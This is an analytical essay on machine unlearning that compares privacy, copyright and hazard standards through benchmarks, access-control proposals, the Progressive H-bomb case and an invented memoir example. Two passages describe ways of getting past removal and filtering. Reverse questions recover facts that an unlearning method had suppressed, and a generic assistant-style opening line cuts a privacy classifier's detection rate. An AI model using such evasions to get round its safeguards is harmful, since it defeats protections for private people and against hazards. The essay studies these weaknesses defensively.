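Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a way to test directly whether a model can work out a removed result for itself, which none of these experiments does. The developer picks a known scientific result T and lists what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the longer chains of reasoning that reach it. The developer makes the model unlearn all of this and checks for leaks. The model then has to produce T again using only basic axioms and tools.

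Yang suggests starting with tasks whose answers a computer can check. For a theorem, the model would have to write a proof that a program such as Lean accepts. For a well-known method of searching text, it would have to write code that passes hidden tests. Yang wants to find out whether models can make discoveries or only recall them, and mentions safety only as one of the usual reasons for unlearning. The position paper reports no results.

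The design shows a problem with using deductive closure for hazards. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model that keeps the axioms fails the logical test for T before the experiment begins. But a student who has learned the axioms of arithmetic doesn't already know every theorem about prime numbers. Yang wants to measure whether the model can derive the theorem from the axioms. A useful standard for hazards has to measure this too, because the agency cares about what a person and a model can work out in a reasonable time, and deductive closure includes everything that follows, however long it takes to derive.

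A developer could run the test on harmless chemistry and use the result to estimate how well removal would hold for dangerous chemistry. But the estimate would go out of date, because a model that reasons better can derive more from the same facts. A later model may be able to recover the removed knowledge by a route that was too long for the model tested.

### Raising the cost of a derivation

The best argument against requiring developers to close every route completely is that making a route slower, harder to follow or more likely to fail will stop some of the people who would otherwise have followed it.

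Official definitions of the risk support this reply. Bogen and colleagues quote a US executive order, since rescinded, that described the concern as models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". Amazon's threshold also concerns help beyond what is publicly available. Neither requires that a hazard be impossible to derive. Under both, a route that a beginner could follow with the model's help is a much bigger problem than one that only an expert could follow unaided.

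Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 12 steps and that a person with a fully informed model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If mistakes are independent and any one ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.9¹², or 28%. A developer then removes the specialised knowledge behind three steps, and the chance of getting each of those right falls to 50%. The overall chance falls to about 5%, although the route is still open.

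But if the person can try 20 times, the chance of at least one success rises back to 63%. And if each step can be checked before the next, a mistake means repeating only that step. The reply is therefore strongest when attempts are slow, expensive or easy to notice, and when failures are hard to diagnose. Its strength also depends on whether the knowledge is available elsewhere. If it is in a library book, removing it from the model delays a determined person by an afternoon.

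The reply helps the agency more than it helps Valk. Valk is harmed once an employer learns her diagnosis, even if he has to ask three questions instead of one. Someone who has derived a hazardous procedure, however, still has to carry it out to do harm.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A laboratory trial gives some idea of how much the practical work matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks either with help from mid-2025 language models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks stood in for a longer piece of work with viruses.

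In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

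The models in the trial had not undergone unlearning for it, so the result supports the view that practical skill can hold people back even when information is easy to get. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study that found frontier models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. If a model with that much knowledge helps a beginner so little in the laboratory, one more derivable fact probably won't greatly change what the beginner can do.

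But the same result also makes removal look less valuable. If a fully informed model gave novices no clear advantage over the internet, removing its knowledge could not have hindered them much. Anyone who cites the trial to argue that partial closure is enough has to accept that, for these users and models, no closure might have been nearly as good.

The trial can't settle either point. Only about nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference, and its interval is consistent with models more than doubling the chance of success on a task. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one specialised piece of knowledge might gain much more. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at explaining why an experiment failed. The trial also didn't compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, which is the comparison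 a developer would need.

### Filters and verified users

Shumailov and colleagues argue for filters to cover what removal can't, but they don't claim that filters solve the problem. Whether a request is harmful can depend on context the filter doesn't have, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

Wybitul proposes giving the system some of that context by checking who the user is. Experts would sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk, and the system would refuse questions in a restricted category unless the user had the right credentials. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Moderately risky laboratory methods would require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per person with existing services, and the most sensitive subjects would require a biosafety certificate. A virologist with the right credentials could then get an answer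 that the same model refuses to give users without them.

Access controls suit this problem better than deletion does, because a derivation is dangerous mainly when certain people have it, and deletion takes the knowledge away from everyone. Access controls also make it harder to assemble a hazardous answer from many innocent-looking questions, because the questions themselves fall into a restricted category.

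Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for everything about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, while one existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Biologists would face nearly all of the extra checks, and some of them work in countries whose certificates a developer might not recognise. The system would also create a privacy risk by linking people's identities to their queries. Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole.

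Filters and access controls don't protect a model that anyone can download. Leaving hazardous data out of training is one of the few protections that remain, so the best choice depends on how the developer releases the model as well as on the hazard.

### The precedent of atomic secrecy

The United States has tried to control derived information by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, define restricted data to include all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Neither definition exempts information that someone works out independently. Critics call this the "born secret" doctrine, because an idea can be secret from the moment somebody has it.

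The doctrine came before a court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even public information could be too dangerous to print once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it. This argument is very close to the claim about derivable routes.

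Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a country avoid unproductive approaches and build the weapon sooner. His reasoning concerned time and effort and did not depend on whether the design could be derived without Morland. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article, so no appeals court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

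The government never tried to close the routes. It left nuclear physics in the textbooks and acted only against the person who put the pieces together in print. In a model, this would be called suppression. It lasted about six months, until a second person supplied the same information. A model's refusal to assemble a procedure has the same weakness if another model will assemble it. Morland's readers still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb, however, because they lacked the materials, factories and money. The agency can't count on such large obstacles for every chemical or biological hazard, so withholding the knowledge may matter more there than it did for the bomb.

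## How current tests treat the three claims, and requests that raise more than one

Designers of an unlearning benchmark choose a consistency standard when they decide which answers count as failures. On WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, a successful model scores no better than random guessing. Two widely used benchmarks for privacy and copyright use nearly the same standard, comparison with a retrained model, although they imitate very different requests. Later benchmarks make finer distinctions, but none of those discussed here covers a single document that raises all three claims.

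### Comparison with a retrained model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) considered a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget her. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, parents' jobs, awards and books. They trained two small models on all the questions and answers, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors completely. Afterwards, they tested the models with questions about the forgotten authors, the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

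For the forgotten authors, the main measure is the truth ratio, which adjusts each probability for the length of the answer:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average. The ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25, so the model still rates the correct answer as more likely. A model that never trained on the author might give 0.2 to each, for a ratio of 1. If unlearning lowered the correct answer to 0.05 and the wrong ones averaged 0.2, the ratio would be 4.

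Maini and colleagues compare these ratios with those of a reference model trained only on the authors it should remember. A statistical test gives the probability, p, of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p counts as good forgetting. Ratios of 0.25 and 4 would both count against a model if the reference model's ratios were near 1, as the retraining standard requires. When the models had to forget two authors, none of the four methods raised p above 0.05. With more authors to forget, some models passed, but they had become useless for other purposes.

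*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for this kind of work, but TOFU leaves out the problem of inference almost entirely. Maini and colleagues invented the writers it describes so that each fact would have only one source. The retained data contains nothing like the charity page that names Ines Valk's drug, so a model that matches the reference would probably pass the logical test too. TOFU also requires a model to forget everything about a person, whereas Valk wants a model to forget one fact about her. Maini and colleagues leave such requests for future work.

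In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider a different claimant, the owner of a text. They test the removal of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and suppose that the owner wants three things from the unlearned model. It should not recite the text or be able to answer questions about it, and nobody should be able to detect that the text was in its training data. The reference is again a model that never trained on the forget set. For the novels, this model trained on a fan wiki about the series instead, because the unlearned model is supposed to keep what the wiki contains.

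The questions about content test much more than wording. One news question asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has taken up, and the model is supposed to have forgotten that he is the Scottish National Party's new treasurer. US copyright law doesn't protect that fact. A question about the novels asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is that there is more in the frying pan. This detail is invented, so it is closer to protected expression, but one such detail is far too little to infringe. A developer could therefore meet a copyright claim in full and still do badly on these questions.

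Some published results come close to this. The table gives scores for the novels, and a higher score means more recitation or more correct answers.

| Model | Recites the novels | Answers questions about the novels | Answers questions from the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
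| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Who's Harry Potter reduced recitation almost to the level of a model that had never trained on the novels, while removing little of the knowledge from the wiki. It is easily the best of the three methods by the standard that copyright suggests, although the recitation score would not detect a translation or a long retelling. It fails MUSE's knowledge test because the model still answers questions about the novels nearly as well as before.

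Lee and colleagues could reply that they meant to model what owners hope for, not what courts would enforce. Their reference model also scores 28.9 on the questions about the novels, so they accept whatever a model can learn from the fan wiki. Some later descriptions of the benchmark omit this allowance. *EvoMU* (2026) treats a lower knowledge score as simply better, which would make NPO's score of zero ideal.

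The detectability measure compares how well an attacker can tell forgotten passages from unseen ones in the unlearned model and in the reference model, and the target is 0. A negative score means that traces remain, and a positive score means that the passages look suspiciously unfamiliar. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 for its own method on the news articles, while two older methods scored above 100. *EvoMU* warns that the measure can vary a lot with the sample of passages. The measure tests whether a text was in the training data, so Valk can't use it to find out whether anyone can infer her diagnosis.

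### Using the law to divide what goes from what stays

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowUnDo, a benchmark that requires less forgetting. For each person or book, it separates an "unlearn scope" from a "retention scope". In the paper's example, a model should forget where J. K. Rowling lives, because that is personal information, but should still be able to name her best-known work.

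Tian and colleagues based the division between what the model should forget and what it should keep on their reading of US copyright law, California's privacy act and the GDPR. For 30 popular books, the model should no longer write revisions or sequels, since the copyright owner controls derivative works. It should still be able to review or recommend the books and give basic information about them, which the researchers consider typical fair use. For 60 invented authors, the model should forget their parents, email addresses and home addresses, but keep their names, genres, birth details and awards.

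This is much closer to a purpose-based standard than TOFU or MUSE. But the privacy list suits people with public careers, and Valk might reasonably want her date of birth classified differently. Fair use also depends on the particular use, so a fixed list can only approximate it. The questions ask for each detail directly, so a model could pass even if someone could work out who an author's parents are from the facts it retained.

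The table shows the percentage of questions on which Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved as it should.

| Method | Privacy: forgets | Privacy: retains | Copyright: forgets | Copyright: retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 96.6 | 2.5 | 99.6 | 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on what to retain | 90.4 | 66.0 | 99.9 | 63.6 |
| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

Gradient ascent does not separate the two scopes at all, so the model forgets both Rowling's address and her novels. Tian and colleagues developed MemFlex, which trains only the parts of the model where a change would affect the material to forget much more than the material to retain. The model still loses almost a fifth of what they interpret the law as allowing it to keep.

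### When one removal damages the other

KnowUnDo tests privacy and copyright separately, but a developer usually has to handle both in one model. In *GRAIL*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on both halves of KnowUnDo and then removed material from it in various orders.

| What they removed | Privacy: forgets | Privacy: retains | Copyright: forgets | Copyright: retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
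| Copyright material only | 19.7 | 85.0 | 99.8 | 79.3 |
| Private material only | 89.9 | 74.7 | 26.8 | 92.8 |
| Copyright, then private | 96.5 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 81.5 |
| Private, then copyright | 95.9 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 75.6 |
| Both at once | 94.3 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| Both, using GRAIL | 90.7 | 85.3 | 98.8 | 93.9 |

Removing only the copyright material also removed 15% of the facts about authors that the model was supposed to keep, and about a fifth of the private details, which were not yet due for removal. When the private material was removed next, the model could answer fewer than half of the legitimate questions about the authors, compared with about two thirds when the order was reversed. How much a model retains about an author's prizes can therefore depend on whether a publisher or another author requested removal first.

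Kim and colleagues trace this to shared parameters. Among the 10% of parameters that mattered most for each kind of material, they found overlaps of up to 34% between privacy and copyright. GRAIL freezes parameters that matter for both forgetting and retaining, or for what the model must retain in both domains, and trains the rest.

The result is a clear improvement, but the experiment may exaggerate the problem. Kim and colleagues put all the training and unlearning into a small set of parameters added to the original model, which probably crowds the two kinds of material together. GRAIL also needs examples from both domains in advance, but requests seldom arrive together. Lee and colleagues describe two people who ask for erasure under the GDPR 31 days apart. Each request has a 30-day deadline, so the developer can't wait and handle both at once.

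### Forgetting narrowly and retaining broadly

SUITE, the most recent of these benchmarks, tests more strictly both what the model forgets and what it retains. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses four topics, with 25 facts each: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question gets the model to reveal it.

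The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question about this fact is "How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?" A reverse question is "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question is "How far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen?", where the model has to identify the disaster before it can give the time.

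The model should keep all its other knowledge. Peleg and colleagues check this with 16 groups of questions, each more distant from the topic than the last. The closest group includes a question about the year of Challenger's first flight, and the most distant groups cover other accidents and space missions. Peleg and colleagues also ask how deep the Challenger Deep is, because some methods damage the model's handling of any sentence that contains the word "Challenger".

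The reverse questions expose failures that direct questions miss. In one test, after RMU scrambled a small Llama model's internal representation of a topic, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but reverse questions recovered all of them. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, did much better. After they used it on all four topics in turn, they could recover 3% of the facts, down from 95%. Accuracy on questions the model should still answer fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%, but on the questions closest to the forgotten topics it fell from 44.0% to 38.7%.

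This is good evidence that a developer can suppress a specific fact under many kinds of question with little damage to related facts, but it isn't evidence that nobody could deduce the fact from what remains. All the questions, including the indirect ones, test whether the model still has the forgotten fact, whereas EDU-RELAT and DUMIC concern supporting facts that imply it. SUITE even discourages a developer from deleting supporting facts, since its retained questions cover "every fact disjoint from the forget target", and a disjoint fact can still reveal the target. For example, if a model keeps the dates on which Jobs resigned from Apple and died, six weeks apart in 2011, anyone can guess that he was seriously ill when he resigned.

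SUITE thus suits a claimant who fears that people will ask about something, and it protects everyone else's knowledge better than the logical test does. To suit a claimant who fears that people will work something out, SUITE would also need questions in which the user supplies the retained facts and asks what follows.

JensUn++ trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information, using wording from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist. This is suppression, but it avoids a serious fault of some other methods, which left models answering a question about Spears with false and damaging claims. Such a reply could pass for an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge when the person is as obscure as Valk, but for Steve Jobs it would plainly reveal that someone had altered the model.

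### A memoir that raises all three claims

In an invented example, the microbiologist Ruth Amsel has published a memoir of her thirty years in a government laboratory. She mentions that her colleague Owen Dace has epilepsy, which he has never made public. One chapter describes work that the government has since restricted, including how her team overcame a problem that had delayed it for a year.

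The training data contains the memoir, several reviews and some microbiology textbooks. It also contains the public findings of an inquiry into a fire at the laboratory. Newspapers had blamed a technician, Carla Boyle, but the inquiry cleared her because it found that Dace had lost consciousness beside a lit burner. The findings didn't mention epilepsy.

Amsel asks the developer to make its model forget her text, Dace asks the same for his illness, and a government agency asks the same for the restricted work. The developer tries an unlearning method and then asks the model six questions. The table shows whether the model's answers meet the purpose-based standards.

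| Question | The model's answer | Privacy | Copyright | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How does the memoir begin? | The first three pages, word for word, about Amsel's childhood | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2. What is the memoir about? | A summary in three sentences, without Dace | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Does Owen Dace have an illness? | Yes, epilepsy | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Why did the inquiry clear Carla Boyle? | Because Dace lost consciousness beside a lit burner | Disputed | Pass | Pass |
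| 5. Where and when did the restricted work take place? | The name of the laboratory and the years | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. How did Amsel's team get past its problem? | An explanation in new words, with gaps filled from the textbooks | Pass | Pass | Fail, if it gives a user substantial extra help |

Answer 6 passes under copyright because Amsel's copyright covers her description of the method but not the method itself. Answer 5 passes under the hazard standard because knowing that the work took place does not help anyone repeat it. Answer 4 is in dispute because a sudden loss of consciousness may indirectly reveal a medical condition, but the information comes from an official inquiry in which the public has an interest.

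No answer clearly fails under more than one standard, so a developer who tests for one claim learns almost nothing about the others. A test for recitation would catch only answer 1. A knowledge score like the one in MUSE would penalize the model for answers 2 and 5, which harm nobody. If the developer followed TOFU and made the model forget everything about Dace, it would also forget his published research. KnowUnDo's categories handle the first three answers sensibly, but they include no hazards and give no rule for Boyle.

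### Where the claims conflict

Privacy forbids the model from disclosing Dace's epilepsy, even though copyright allows it. The developer can comply with both by deleting the fact, because copyright gives Amsel no right to have it repeated.

The conflict matters when someone is entitled to an answer. Suppose a critic asks the model whether Amsel was right to disclose a colleague's illness. Tian and colleagues put reviews of a book in the retention scope for copyright, while Dace's illness clearly belongs in the unlearn scope for privacy. KnowUnDo doesn't test this conflict, because its questions about books and its questions about people are in separate sets. Privacy should probably prevail, since the model can discuss whether memoirists should write about their colleagues' health without naming Dace or his condition.

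Filters raise a different difficulty because they have to recognise what they block. The developer may end up with a list that pairs Dace's name with his illness, and anyone who obtained it would learn what Dace wanted to hide, along with the secrets of everyone else on the list. Similarly, a filter that catches recitation needs a copy of Amsel's text, or at least a coded fingerprint of it, and a filter for the restricted work needs some description of it.

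A fingerprint is enough to catch exact copying, but it would miss a paraphrase. A general rule is better for Dace. If the model declines to discuss the health of any named private person, the developer does not need to record anything about Dace. However, the model will also refuse harmless questions, such as whether an athlete at a local club has recovered from a broken leg.

The hardest conflict concerns Boyle. To stop people from inferring Dace's illness, the developer could delete the inquiry's finding about the fire. The model would then keep the old newspaper stories that blamed Boyle but lose the explanation that cleared her. She has made no request, and the developer might not notice the harm to her.

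The developer can serve both Boyle and Dace by keeping the finding that the fire was not Boyle's fault and deleting only the explanation that involves Dace. That would break the inference and leave Boyle's record intact, though a historian of the laboratory would lose a true and relevant detail. An automatic method such as DUMIC, which weighs facts only by the model's confidence in them, might not select this deletion. Peleg and colleagues' approach could help if the developer thought to include questions about Boyle among the retained ones.

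### The strictest standard or a mixture of remedies

One way to settle these conflicts is to treat everything in the memoir as strictly as Dace's illness. The developer would remove the book, and then any review or public record from which someone could infer its contents. Nobody would have to decide which claim each fact falls under, and the developer couldn't choose the least strict label. If the removal is thorough, the protection would also last after people download the model.

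However, all six answers would have to go, including the two that pass under every standard, and Boyle would lose her defence. The model would also lose other knowledge. When Lee and colleagues increased the news to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the models lost more of what they should have kept, and they also lost more with each successive request.

Even then, the strictest treatment might not help Dace, because readers may wonder why a model can't answer any questions about a published and reviewed memoir.

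Alternatively, the developer could give each claim its own remedy. It could remove the memoir's text and the review sentences that mention Dace's health from the training data, and edit the inquiry's finding as described. It could then add the general rule about private people's health and answer questions about the laboratory method only for verified users. The model would lose answers 1 and 3, ordinary users would no longer get answer 6, answer 4 would become shorter, and answers 2 and 5 would stay.

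Figures from KnowUnDo give a rough idea of how well unlearning and filtering could work together. The unlearning method MemFlex left about 17% of the private details accessible on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise private questions, as a filter would, and it caught 83.6% of them. If the two failed independently, about 2.8% of the private details would get through both. The combination would answer about 79% of the legitimate questions, slightly fewer than MemFlex alone.

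But when the researchers added a generic opening line that began by telling the model it was a helpful assistant, the classifier caught only 51.3%. On the same assumption, and if the added line did not make MemFlex do worse, 8.3% would get past both. The true figure could be higher, since an unusual phrasing might defeat both remedies. The classifier was small and its design was old, so a modern filter would probably do better.

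To mix remedies, somebody also has to read the memoir closely enough to sort its contents and notice Boyle. A developer with thousands of requests will want to automate this, and the program will make mistakes. If the requests arrive months apart, later removals may damage material that earlier ones left intact, as Kim and colleagues found.

For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, these drawbacks seem easier to accept than losing all six answers. A downloadable model is a harder case, because anyone can disable the rule about health and the check on users. The developer can still remove the text and edit the public record before release. But the agency would have to rely on removal alone, and the textbooks would still be in the training data.
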